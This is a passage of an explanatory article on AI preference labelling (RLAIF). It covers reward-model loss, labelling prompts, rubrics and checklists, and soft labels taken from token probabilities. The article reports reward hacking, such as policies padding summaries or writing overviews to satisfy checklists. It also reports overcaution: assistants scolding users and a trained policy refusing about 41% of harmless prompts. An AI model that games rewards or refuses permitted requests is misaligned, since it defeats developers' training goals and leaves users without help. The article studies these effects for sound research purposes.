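# AI Feedback for Preference Labelling: How Prompts, Written Reasoning and Token Probabilities Affect Label Quality

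## What an AI preference label is and how its quality is measured

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on the judgments of another language model. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped produce ChatGPT and many other chatbots. In RLHF, people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Each mark is called a preference label. In RLAIF, a language model called the AI labeller provides these labels.

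Developers collect comparisons because many of the qualities they want, such as tact or safety, have no single correct answer to imitate. People also often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). But RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of labels, and human labelling is slow and expensive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that labelling a pair of summaries costs about $0.67 with a human and $0.06 with an AI, based on list prices from September 2023 and two queries to the AI labeller per pair. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeller, so the tenfold gap is rough.

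### One pair, from post to policy

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and usually samples the next token from those probabilities. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, which is about −0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and about −1.61 for a probability of 0.2. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which in this case are responses.

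One of the examples Lee and colleagues give is a Reddit post by someone who adopted kittens that turned out to have a parasite. The writer asks whether the agency must refund the adoption fee, given that it had disclaimed responsibility for vet bills. The task is to summarise the post. A policy already trained on example summaries produces two candidates, which differ because each token is sampled at random. Summary 1 includes the disclaimer, the diagnosis of Giardia two days after the adoption, and the question about the fee. Summary 2 includes only the parasite and the owner's wish for the agency to pay.

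The labeller then receives a prompt containing instructions, the post and both summaries, which ends by asking for the number of the preferred summary. In this case, the labeller favoured Summary 1 in its written reasoning, citing coherence and coverage. A hard label would record only the winner, giving Summary 1 a 1 and Summary 2 a 0, while a soft label would keep a probability for each. Repeating this over a large set of pairs produces a preference dataset. The summarization experiments used a dataset of about 92,000 pairs, which OpenAI had built from Reddit posts and human ratings.

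The next step turns the labels into a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a single response and returns a score. Developers usually make one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its output layer and fitting a new layer that produces one number. Write r(winner) and r(loser) for the scores of the two summaries. A statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices:

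P(winner beats loser) = sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible, which means making this loss small, on average, over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

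The loss is higher when the reward model gives the label a lower probability. If the model scores the preferred summary two points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the preferred summary two points below the other, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score does not change it, and a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

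Under this formula, a wrong label has a larger effect than a correct one when the reward model already ranks the pair correctly. Suppose the model scores the better kitten summary two points higher, but the labeller picked the worse one. The size of the correction that training applies to the score difference is one minus the probability the model gave to the label, so the correction is 0.12 for a correct label and 0.88 for a wrong one. The wrong label's correction is about seven times as large and in the wrong direction. Training on other pairs will counteract it, provided their labels do not share the mistake.

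In the last step, the policy writes summaries of posts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the initial model. Lee and colleagues maximised 0.95 times the reward minus 0.05 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the initial model's. Without a penalty, the policy may find text that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. Even with the penalty, Lee and colleagues' trained policies often ended summaries with extra full stops and spaces, possibly because of reward hacking. The researchers removed these before showing the summaries to human evaluators.

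Direct preference optimization trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It keeps the loss above but replaces each score with a constant times the difference between two log-probabilities of the response, the policy's minus the starting model's. Lee and colleagues also had the labeller score each new response from 1 to 10 during training, without storing any pairwise labels.

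### Where the method came from

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method and its name in *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022. They wanted to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. For each label, they gave a language model a conversation, a written principle and two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and used its log-probabilities for the two options as the label. They then trained the reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

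Crowdworkers found the assistant trained on AI harm labels less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. This is weaker evidence for AI labels than it seems, because the assistants differed in more than the source of their labels. The one with AI labels began reinforcement learning from a model that had learned to revise its harmful answers, while the other began from a plain pretrained model. The human labels also came from an earlier period, when crowdworkers tended to reward evasive refusals, whereas crowdworkers in the final comparison had instructions to favour replies that engaged with the question. Bai and colleagues acknowledge both differences.

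In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google made a more direct comparison, published at ICML in 2024. They ran the pipeline with human labels and again with labels from PaLM 2 Large, the largest PaLM 2 model, on three tasks: summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Human evaluators had no significant preference between the two policies for summaries or helpful dialogue, but for harmless dialogue they rated the AI-labelled policy's replies harmless more often. The study also measured the labels themselves, before any training, under about a dozen variants of the labelling prompt, which is why so much later work starts from it. PaLM 2 is now old, so its percentages are a poor guide to what a labeller can do in 2026, but the study's ways of measuring label quality remain more useful.

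### Three meanings of a good label

The measure closest to the label itself is labeller agreement, the share of pairs on which the AI label matches the human one. For D pairs it is

agreement = (1/D) × Σ 1[AI winner of pair i = human winner of pair i]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues, who call this AI labeler alignment, first convert each soft label to a hard one, so that a verdict of 0.51 to 0.49 counts exactly as much as one of 0.99 to 0.01. Coin-flipping would score 50%. The kitten pair adds a match if the human annotator chose Summary 1 as well.

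Annotators disagree among themselves, so it is less obvious what a perfect score would be. On OpenAI's summary pairs, an earlier estimate put agreement between annotators at 73 to 77%, and PaLM 2 Large reached 78.0% with its best prompt. This does not establish that the labeller matched human reliability, because the researchers computed the 78.0% only on pairs where the annotator had expressed high confidence, which are probably easier. If the human range also covers harder pairs, the comparison favours the model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) still checks newer open models against human labels, using 1,000-pair samples of the same kinds of data.

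The agreement rate measures how often a labeller errs, but not whether its errors follow a pattern. Two labellers could both agree with people on 78% of pairs, with one erring at random, mostly where the summaries are nearly equal, and the other erring because it favours the longer summary. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but a reward model trained on the second labeller's output will learn to reward length. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formalises this distinction by comparing probabilities instead of single verdicts. Under its definition, an AI labeller is biased on a pair if the probability that it prefers the first response differs from the probability that a person would. Most datasets hold only one human label per pair, which is not enough to reveal that difference for any one pair.

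Reward-model accuracy picks up some of what agreement misses. Here one trains a reward model on the labels, shows it pairs that it has never seen and that people have labelled, and counts how often it gives the human favourite the higher score. The test is of what the labels taught as a body. Lee and colleagues report these accuracies on held-out human preferences:

| Task | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels | Gap in points |
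|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% | 8.2 |
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% | 5.1 |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% | 2.4 |

Human labels do best in every row, but the comparison favours them because the test labels come from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model that has learned the habits of one pool of annotators scores higher on this test, whether or not other people share those habits.

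Developers ultimately care about the finished policy. Human evaluators compare its responses with those of another policy on new prompts, and its win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Lee and colleagues had three people rank each of about 2,000 sets of responses. For harmless dialogue, they instead asked evaluators to label each reply harmless or harmful, because many replies were equally safe.

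Win rates can favour longer summaries. The policy trained on AI labels beat the starting policy on 71% of summaries, but its summaries averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 for the starting policy. A statistical adjustment to equal length reduced the win rate to 59%. The researchers call the adjustment crude, but it suggests that a good part of the raw margin came from a preference for longer summaries. The win rate of the policy trained on human labels fell by about as much under the same adjustment.

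The three measures need not rise and fall together. In one of Google's tests, the more accurate of two reward models produced the policy that people liked less. Such cases are to be expected, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also needs them to be some distance apart. If a reward model correctly ranks everything the policy is likely to write but gives it all nearly the same score, it is perfectly accurate yet provides almost no signal for improving the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this, in which the minimum training time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the bound tenfold. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for training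 one policy and poorly for another.

As training proceeds, the policy's responses also become less like the labelled ones. Liu and colleagues warn that training selects for high scores, and that the reward model overrates some of the highest-scoring responses. A test on held-out pairs may miss this entirely because it samples the old responses.

Experiments in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) support this. The researchers trained policies with 17 reward models and compared the results with each reward model's accuracy on a benchmark where it must pick the one right response out of four. Reward models with very low accuracy led to poor policies. But among reward models built from the same starting model as the policy and trained on similar prompts, any score from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of about the same quality. When the reward model was built from a different starting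 model, the policy often did badly even if the benchmark score was among the highest. Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training. That seems right, and it applies even more to labeller agreement, which is one step further from the policy.

Most work on labelling technique nevertheless relies on agreement, because measuring it requires no training run. Lee and colleagues could test a new prompt on three or four thousand pairs per task and discard it if agreement fell. They had to decide what to ask the labeller, whether to have it reason in writing first, and how to convert its output into a label.

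## How the question is put to the labeller: instructions, criteria and examples

The labelling prompt that Lee and colleagues used has up to four parts. A preamble states the task and any criteria. Exemplars, which are worked examples with the answers filled in, may come next. The pair to label follows, and a short ending then leads into the answer. For summaries the ending is "Preferred Summary=", after which the most natural next token is 1 or 2.

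One of the examples is a Reddit post by someone who has fallen out with a close friend of four years and wonders whether to wish her a happy birthday, followed by two summaries and the answer, "Preferred Summary=1". Next comes a dividing line with an instruction to follow the instructions and example above it, and then the new post. Prompts are called zero-shot if they contain no examples and two-shot if they contain two.

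Lee and colleagues tried two styles of preamble. The one they call Base tells the model that it is an expert summary rater and should "output 1 or 2 to indicate which summary is better". The Detailed preamble resembles the instructions that human annotators usually get. It describes a good summary as a shorter text that keeps the essence and the purpose of the original, and then defines four criteria:

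- Coherence: the summary is easy to understand on its own. Being understandable matters more than perfect grammar.
- Accuracy: it adds nothing that is missing from the post, does not mix people up and does not mislead.
- Coverage: it includes the main information a reader needs to understand the situation, and it matches the purpose of the post, such as asking for advice.
- Overall quality: it represents the post well, taking in the other three criteria and anything else the rater finds important.

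The Detailed preamble gives no weights for its criteria. If one summary is short and accurate and the other is fuller but contains a mistake, the labeller still has to decide which fault is worse.

### Principles as multiple-choice questions

In their multiple-choice prompts, Bai and colleagues put the written principle between the conversation and the two options, (A) and (B). One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and continues with an instruction to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The prompt ends with "The answer is:".

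The principle serves as both instruction and criterion. This one contains two tests that can conflict, since a curt refusal may be the less harmful reply without being the friendlier one. The labeller has to settle such conflicts by itself, as it does with the Detailed preamble. (Each label used one of 16 principles, drawn at random.)

With this design, developers can change what the policy learns by editing a sentence, whereas RLHF would require a new round of human labelling. Bai and colleagues tried this after some of their policies, trained for too long, began to scold users or pad replies with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage the labeller from choosing over-reactive or accusatory replies, and behaviour seemed to improve. They describe the improvement as qualitative, so its size is unknown.

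For harmless dialogue, Lee and colleagues reversed the question, using a preamble that tells the model to choose the most harmful response. In one exemplar, a user asks how to embezzle money. The first reply deflects, the second explains common methods, and the answer given is "Preferred Response=2". A developer who uses this prompt must therefore invert every label before training, since the original labels would reward the policy for harmful replies. If the model gives the second reply a probability of 0.8, the first reply should receive 0.8 in the preference dataset.

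Inversion also assumes that labellers treat "more harmful" and "less harmful" as exact opposites, which they may not. Bai and colleagues suspect that their earlier human labels favoured evasive replies partly because they had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful reply at each step.

### What preambles and exemplars changed in 2023

Lee and colleagues compared these prompts using PaLM 2 Large. The table gives labeller agreement for the prompts that did not ask for written reasoning.

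| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, zero-shot | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, one-shot | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Base, two-shot | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed, zero-shot | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, one-shot | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed, two-shot | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, eight-shot | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

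Most of the differences are small enough that chance could explain them. Each score is based on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so its 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points. If two prompts had been tested on separate samples, the gap between them would need to exceed about 2 points to be statistically significant.

However, the labeller judged the same pairs with both prompts, which makes the comparison more precise because only pairs where the prompts led to different winners can affect the gap. If the winners differed on a tenth of the 3,500 pairs, the margin of error on the gap would fall to about 1 point. The Detailed preamble's 1.3-point gain on summaries would exceed the margin if the winners differed on fewer than about 15% of pairs, but that share can't be calculated from the agreement rates alone. So the gain on summaries may well be real, while the changes of −0.2 and +0.7 points on dialogue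 are too small to interpret.

Two results are clearly larger than the noise. Two exemplars added 2.7 points to the Base prompt on harmless dialogue, and eight exemplars cost the Detailed prompt 7.6 points on summaries. (The text of the paper puts the best gain on harmlessness at 1.7 points, but its own table gives 69.4% and 72.1%. The gains it states for the other two tasks match the table, so 1.7 is probably a slip.)

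Lee and colleagues suggest that the Detailed preamble helped with summaries because summarization is more complex than judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Agreement was highest on summaries, but that set included only pairs with confident human labels, so the agreement rates cannot confirm that summarization is the harder task. A simpler explanation is that the people who labelled the summaries may have worked from definitions similar to those in the preamble. Giving the model those definitions would then bring its labels closer to theirs, however complex the task. If so, developers should expect less benefit from criteria that the annotators never saw.

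The effect of the exemplars is harder to explain. They mostly lowered agreement on summaries and helpful dialogue, although by small amounts. To check whether they had chosen bad exemplars, the researchers ran the Base one-shot prompt on summaries ten more times, each with a different exemplar picked at random. The best of the ten reached 76.1%, the same as the prompt with no exemplar. This is fairly strong evidence against a benefit from a single exemplar, because taking the best of ten runs favours the exemplars. It is weaker evidence about the eight-shot result, which comes from one prompt and one task. The researchers also confirmed that every input fitted within the model's context length, so truncated prompts were not the cause.

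They explain this by saying that PaLM 2 already understood summarization and helpfulness well enough that exemplars were unnecessary or distracting. This is hard to reconcile with their account of the preambles, because summarization would have to be complex enough to need detailed instructions but understood too well to need examples, and harmlessness would have to be the reverse.

The unusual wording of the harmlessness prompt offers another explanation. It instructs the model to choose the most harmful response but ends with "Preferred Response=", which suggests the better one. An exemplar whose "preferred" response gives instructions for embezzlement makes clear that "preferred" means more harmful. If the zero-shot prompt had the same preamble and ending, part of the 2.7 points could come from clearing up this ambiguity. Rerunning the zero-shot prompt with a request for the less harmful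 response would test this.

Exemplars also served a different purpose in the earlier work. Bai and colleagues took most of their labels from a pretrained model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and such a model needs examples to pick up the format of the task. PaLM 2 had been tuned to follow instructions, as have practically all the models a developer would now use as a labeller. For these models, an exemplar is worth the added length mainly when it clarifies something the instructions leave unclear.

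### Rewording can change labels without changing agreement

Two prompts with the same agreement rate can produce quite different labels. If a new wording changes the winner on 10% of pairs, and half of those changes move towards the human label and half away from it, the agreement rate stays the same. Hundreds of labels could therefore differ between the two preambles on helpful dialogue, even though their agreement rates are only 0.2 points apart.

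In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 880 items that people had already labelled and gave them to 25 language models from six providers. Each item came with two differently worded instructions for the same decision, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The items covered four tasks: judging whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses.

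A model can also change its verdict when it receives the identical prompt twice, because its output involves some randomness. The researchers therefore ran each wording twice, making four runs per item. They measured how often a model agreed with itself on the same wording and subtracted this from how often it agreed across the two wordings. The difference is the change in agreement due to rewording alone. It can mislead when a model is very erratic, because agreement is already low and rewording can't reduce it much further. The researchers did not interpret results where agreement on the identical prompt fell below 90%.

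Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the researchers' threshold for a practically meaningful effect. Agreement fell most on the coherence ratings, by roughly three times the next largest drop. Within a model family, size did not predict stability, so a developer cannot assume that a larger labeller from the same family will be less sensitive to rewording.

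For preference labelling, this favours pairwise judging, in which the labeller compares two responses in one prompt, over pointwise judging, in which it scores each response alone. The five-point scale is only part of the reason, because coherence remained the least stable task when the researchers collapsed its ratings into two levels. This suggests that the criterion itself is vague.

Writing two equivalent instructions is difficult. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of this benchmark in which one template reversed the meaning of the answers, inflating the measured disagreement for every model. Forgetting to invert the answers in a harmlessness dataset would have a similar effect.

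The two prompts in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) differ in more than style. Both allow a verdict of A, B or tie, but the first lists helpfulness, correctness and completeness as criteria, while the second lists none and includes an instruction to think step by step. The more useful result is that verdicts flip much more often on some questions than on others. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the flip rate was between 0% and 4% on three knowledge questions and between 28% and 46% on three coding questions. The study used only twelve questions, which is too few to establish that coding is the problem. But the results suggest that a few pairs account for most of the instability, which an average over a whole dataset would hide.

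### Criteria written for each prompt

The Detailed preamble applies the same four criteria to every post. Much work from 2025 and 2026 instead gives the labeller a separate list of criteria for each prompt. Researchers tend to call the list a checklist if its items are yes/no and a rubric if the items also have weights, though usage varies.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula, base deficit × body weight × 0.3, gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is dangerous. Of the rubric's seven items, two are essential (applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq), three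 are important, one is optional, and one is a pitfall (failing to mention the risk of overcorrection).

A labeller told only to pick the better answer would need to know how to treat acidosis. With the rubric, which takes that knowledge from the reference answer, the labeller only needs to check whether the answer recommends about 150 mEq.

To measure the effect on judgments, Gunjal and colleagues took answers to health questions that practitioners had approved and edited each one to make a worse version. Models of several sizes then scored both versions from 1 to 10, with and without the rubric. For every size of model, the rubric raised the share of pairs in which the approved answer scored higher, and it helped the small models most. Rubrics that a model had written without seeing a reference answer also improved on scoring without a rubric, but by less. The test favours rubrics because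 a deliberate edit tends to remove or corrupt a specific point of the kind a rubric lists, whereas two unedited answers may differ in ways that no rubric item covers.

The researchers also trained a policy with a fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision and correctness, as the reward. It did worse than training with rubrics written for each question, which they attribute to the generic list missing requirements and common mistakes. The same problem may explain why the Detailed preamble gained so little. A capable labeller can already interpret "accuracy" fairly well, and a definition of the word does not specify which facts to look for.

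Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, built preference labels from checklists for 130,000 user instructions. They tried two ways of writing the checklists. In the first, they prompted a model to extract requirements from the instruction. In the second, they generated responses of varying quality and had a model list all the ways they could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each item.

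To produce a label, a large open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each response on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 of these scores. If a short program can check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they average its result with the model's score. The response with the higher weighted average over all items wins. They keep only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and train the policy on these with direct preference optimization.

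The most informative comparison uses the same judge and a nearly identical prompt, but no checklist. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the starting policy scored 78.1. Training on labels from the judge alone lowered the score to 76.1, while training on checklist labels raised it to 84.1. On FollowBench, the starting policy met every constraint in 71.4% of cases. This fell to 70.3% after training without checklists and rose to 75.3% after training with them.

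The checklist may not account for all of this gain, because the checklist labels also used the program checks, a different filter for pairs and many more judgments per response. The two benchmarks also score responses against lists of requirements, which is close to what the training rewarded. On AlpacaEval, which compares responses to everyday requests, the policy trained with a conventional reward model had a win rate of 44.8%, against 36.2% for the one trained with checklists. Checklists seem to help most when a good response is one that meets stated requirements.

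Checklists based on likely failures also led to better policies than checklists extracted from the instruction on two of three instruction-following benchmarks, and did about equally well on the third. An extracted checklist mostly repeats an instruction the labeller has already read. As with the medical rubrics, criteria were more useful when they added something the labeller would not have considered unprompted.

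Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested labels without training a policy. They had eight judges compare 885 pairs with human verdicts, including some pairs designed to mislead a language model. Six of the judges were least accurate without a checklist, even though they wrote out their reasons in that condition. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, was one of the two exceptions.

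The researchers also tried using a checklist only where a judge was unsure. They asked each judge ten times without a checklist, and added one if the votes were split beyond a threshold. This significantly improved accuracy in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. When the same models rated single responses from 1 to 5, selective use gave no significant improvement in any combination.

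Furuhashi and colleagues took the checklists that had reduced one small model's agreement with human verdicts and removed items one at a time. Removing an item increased agreement in about 42% of cases, though usually only slightly. The researchers read a sample of the items whose removal helped and judged over 85% of them reasonable. They suspect that the human verdicts were inconsistent, but the annotators may also have understood what these items required and thought it unimportant. Measuring agreement cannot distinguish between these explanations.

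These three studies date from 2025 and used weaker judges than the models available in late 2026. Small judges gained most from rubrics, and having no checklist was not GPT-4o's worst condition, so generic or obvious criteria probably do little to improve a current frontier model's labels. Criteria that contain expert knowledge, or that describe what a particular group of users wants, should stay useful for longer.

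### Rewarding what is easy to check

Checklists are also open to reward hacking. Viswanathan and colleagues found early on that their policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, presumably because an overview can mention every item. The researchers then added one requirement to all 130,000 checklists, with the maximum weight: the response must address the request directly, without excess or off-topic material, and suit the request's context and tone.

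Adding up rubric items can favour the worse answer even when each item is sensible. Gunjal and colleagues give essential items a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In one version of their method, the score is the weight of the items that a response satisfies divided by the total weight, which is 5.3 for the bicarbonate rubric. Suppose one answer calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it. A lenient judge might credit the formula, the working, the patient data and the optional remark on how severe the acidosis is, for a score of 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51. A second answer recommends about 150 mEq and explains that faster correction is risky, but shows no working. It scores 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49. The dangerous answer would be labelled as the better one because the rubric has more items about calculation than about safety.

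Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating. A judge that sees all the items together can let one serious error, such as a dangerous dose, decide the rating, but nobody can see how it weighed the items.

Program checks show the problem most clearly. In one example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the request was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and the response was a string of nonsense in several languages. A program that tested whether the text was Spanish gave it 100. A model that judged it against a checklist gave it 0, but the same model gave it 100 without the checklist. In this case, the checklist exposed a failure that both the program and the general question missed.

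Whether the programs helped depended on the model being trained. Removing them lowered the FollowBench result from 75.3% to 73.8% for a model that already followed instructions, but raised it from 51.7% to 55.3% for a base model that had not been tuned to do so. A model that cannot yet write a good response may gain the most from easy formal requirements and learn those first, though the experiment was not designed to test this. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes later work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone. This supports using programs only where the property they test is nearly all that matters.

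Checklists work less well for judging safety. Viswanathan and colleagues also tested their checklist scores on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners. The scores identified the right response in 90.0% of ordinary chat pairs but only 71.4% of safety pairs, where two conventional reward models reached 90.5% and 93.0%. The researchers say they did not design the method for safety. The result is probably weak because the checklist items come from the user's instruction. If the user requests something harmful, the items describe the harmful answer in detail, so a proper refusal fails nearly all of them.

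*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) derives preferences from fixed rules instead of asking the model which response is better. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct classifies the topic of a prompt and answers nine yes/no questions about the prompt and the response, such as whether the user wants explicit steps and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules then turn these answers into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. If two responses to a prompt receive different verdicts, the one with the better verdict is preferred. If the verdicts are equal, or no rule applies to one of the responses, the pair gets no label.

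Because the answers and the rules are on record, anyone can recompute a label without calling the model again and see which answer decided it. Lyu and Rahmani add that a reproducible label can still be wrong, since the model may have misclassified the prompt. When they tested the model on 200 prompts, all eight of its unusable outputs came on harmful prompts about self-harm, where errors matter a great deal.

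The rules can produce a bad label even when the labeller answers every yes/no question correctly. For example, a user might ask for steps to support a friend who self-harms. The topic counts as sensitive, the user wants steps, and a useful reply contains substantive information. One of the eight rules classifies any such reply as harmful compliance, because none of the yes/no questions separates dangerous instructions from safe advice. A refusal would count as justified and be labelled the better response. The policy that Lyu and Rahmani trained on 465 pairs refused about 41% of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, although it is unclear from that figure alone how much the labels contributed.

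An ordinary AI labeller might make the same mistake, but a developer would have little evidence of why. Here, the developer can use the record to trace the mistake to the rule. To fix the rule, the developer would have to add a question about whether the information is dangerous and have the language model answer it for every stored response.

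## Answer-token probabilities as soft labels

When a labelling prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", the model only has to add "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues build a soft label from the probabilities the model computes for those two tokens, rather than letting it write one and recording a hard label. This takes no extra computation, since the model has to compute the probabilities before it can write either token.

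### From log-probabilities to a label

Suppose summary A comes first in the prompt and summary B second. The labeller gives "1" a log-probability of −0.4 and "2" a log-probability of −1.6, which correspond to probabilities of 0.670 and 0.202. These add up to only 0.872, because the model also gives some probability to the other tokens in its vocabulary. Dividing by the sum corrects for this:

P(A wins, with A first) = e^(−0.4) / (e^(−0.4) + e^(−1.6)) = 0.670 / 0.872 = 0.77

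This calculation, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the results, is the softmax function. With two options, it reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between their log-probabilities. Here the difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) = 0.77.

The developer then swaps the summaries, runs the prompt again and averages the two results.

| Order in the prompt | Log-probability of "1" | Log-probability of "2" | Probability that A wins |
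|---|---|---|---|
| A first | −0.4 | −1.6 | 0.77 |
| B first | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.55 |
| Average | | | 0.66 |

The soft label is 0.66 for A and 0.34 for B. In the second run A's token is "2", which is easy to get wrong in code. A program that averaged the probability of "1" over both runs would get (0.77 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.61, which measures the labeller's bias towards the first position rather than its preference for A.

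The method is still in use, though it requires access to log-probabilities. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it on 13 open models in *System1-Arena*, a benchmark of quick decisions. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models always reason before answering, so they read those models' probabilities at the start of the final answer instead of at the end of the prompt. Seven closed models were available only through their companies' text interfaces, so they asked these models to write out a number for each option to get a full set of probabilities.

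Some newer services return a probability for each option without generating any text. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, cost Chen and colleagues $0.038 per 1,000 requests. At that price, labelling 1,000 pairs in both orders would cost about 8 cents, compared with $60 at Lee and colleagues' 2023 estimate. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ in length, but cost is no longer much of a reason to label each pair in only one order. A cheap service may still be a poor labeller, and Microsoft-Decision-1 was right 68.5% of the time on the benchmark's judging tasks.

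### Probability on other tokens

The softmax over "1" and "2" ignores all other tokens. In the example, this made little difference because the other tokens held only 13% of the probability in the first run and 10% in the second. But if "1" had a probability of 0.02 and "2" a probability of 0.01, the softmax would still give 0.67 for "1", even though the model put only 3% of its probability on the two digits. A model that put 0.67 on "1" and 0.33 on "2" would produce the same label.

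How much this matters depends on where the rest of the probability lies. Some may be on a space, a line break or the first word of "The first summary is better", and the model might well have gone on to name the same winner. But some may also be on "Both", "Neither" or the start of a refusal. If a labeller gives "Both" 0.6, "1" 0.3 and "2" 0.1, the softmax produces a label of 0.75 in favour of the first summary, even though most of the probability was on a tie.

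In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) wrote the first words of the answer themselves, such as "Rating A:", when open models gave no reasoning, so that the next token would naturally be a number. If an answer did not follow the requested format, they looked for the last position where the valid answers together held more than half of the probability. If there was none, they recorded a tie, or the lowest score if the model was rating responses. The lowest score seems a poor default, because it records the judge's formatting failure as a low-quality response. For preference labels, it would be safer to store the combined probability of "1" and "2" and rerun or drop the pairs where it is low.

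A company's interface may also omit part of the distribution. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, which is enough when the answer is one of two digits. But when Wang and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 99 without reasoning, the score tokens among those 20 accounted for only about 90% of the probability on average.

### Position bias and what swapping cancels

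Position bias is a tendency to prefer the response in a particular position, whatever it contains. Lee and colleagues measured it on summaries, using their detailed prompt with written reasoning. They showed the labeller each pair in both orders and counted the pairs for which it chose the same position twice, which meant choosing a different summary each time.

| Labeller | Same position chosen in both orders | Usual position in those cases |
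|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18% of pairs | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% of pairs | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% of pairs | Second (99%) |

PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model, has a strong bias towards the second summary. It chose the same position twice on 56% of pairs, picking the second summary both times on about 55% of all pairs and the first both times on fewer than 1%. A labeller that guessed at random would also choose the same position twice on about half of the pairs, but those choices would be split evenly between the two positions. The direction of the bias also changes between PaLM 2 L and PaLM 2 S, so a developer can't apply a correction measured on one model to another, even within a family.

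The effect of averaging on this is easier to see in log-odds, the difference between the two log-probabilities. In the example, the log-odds for A are 1.2 when A comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. These equal 0.7 + 0.5 and 0.7 − 0.5, where 0.7 is the part that doesn't depend on A's position and 0.5 is the advantage of coming first. Any pair of results can be split this way.

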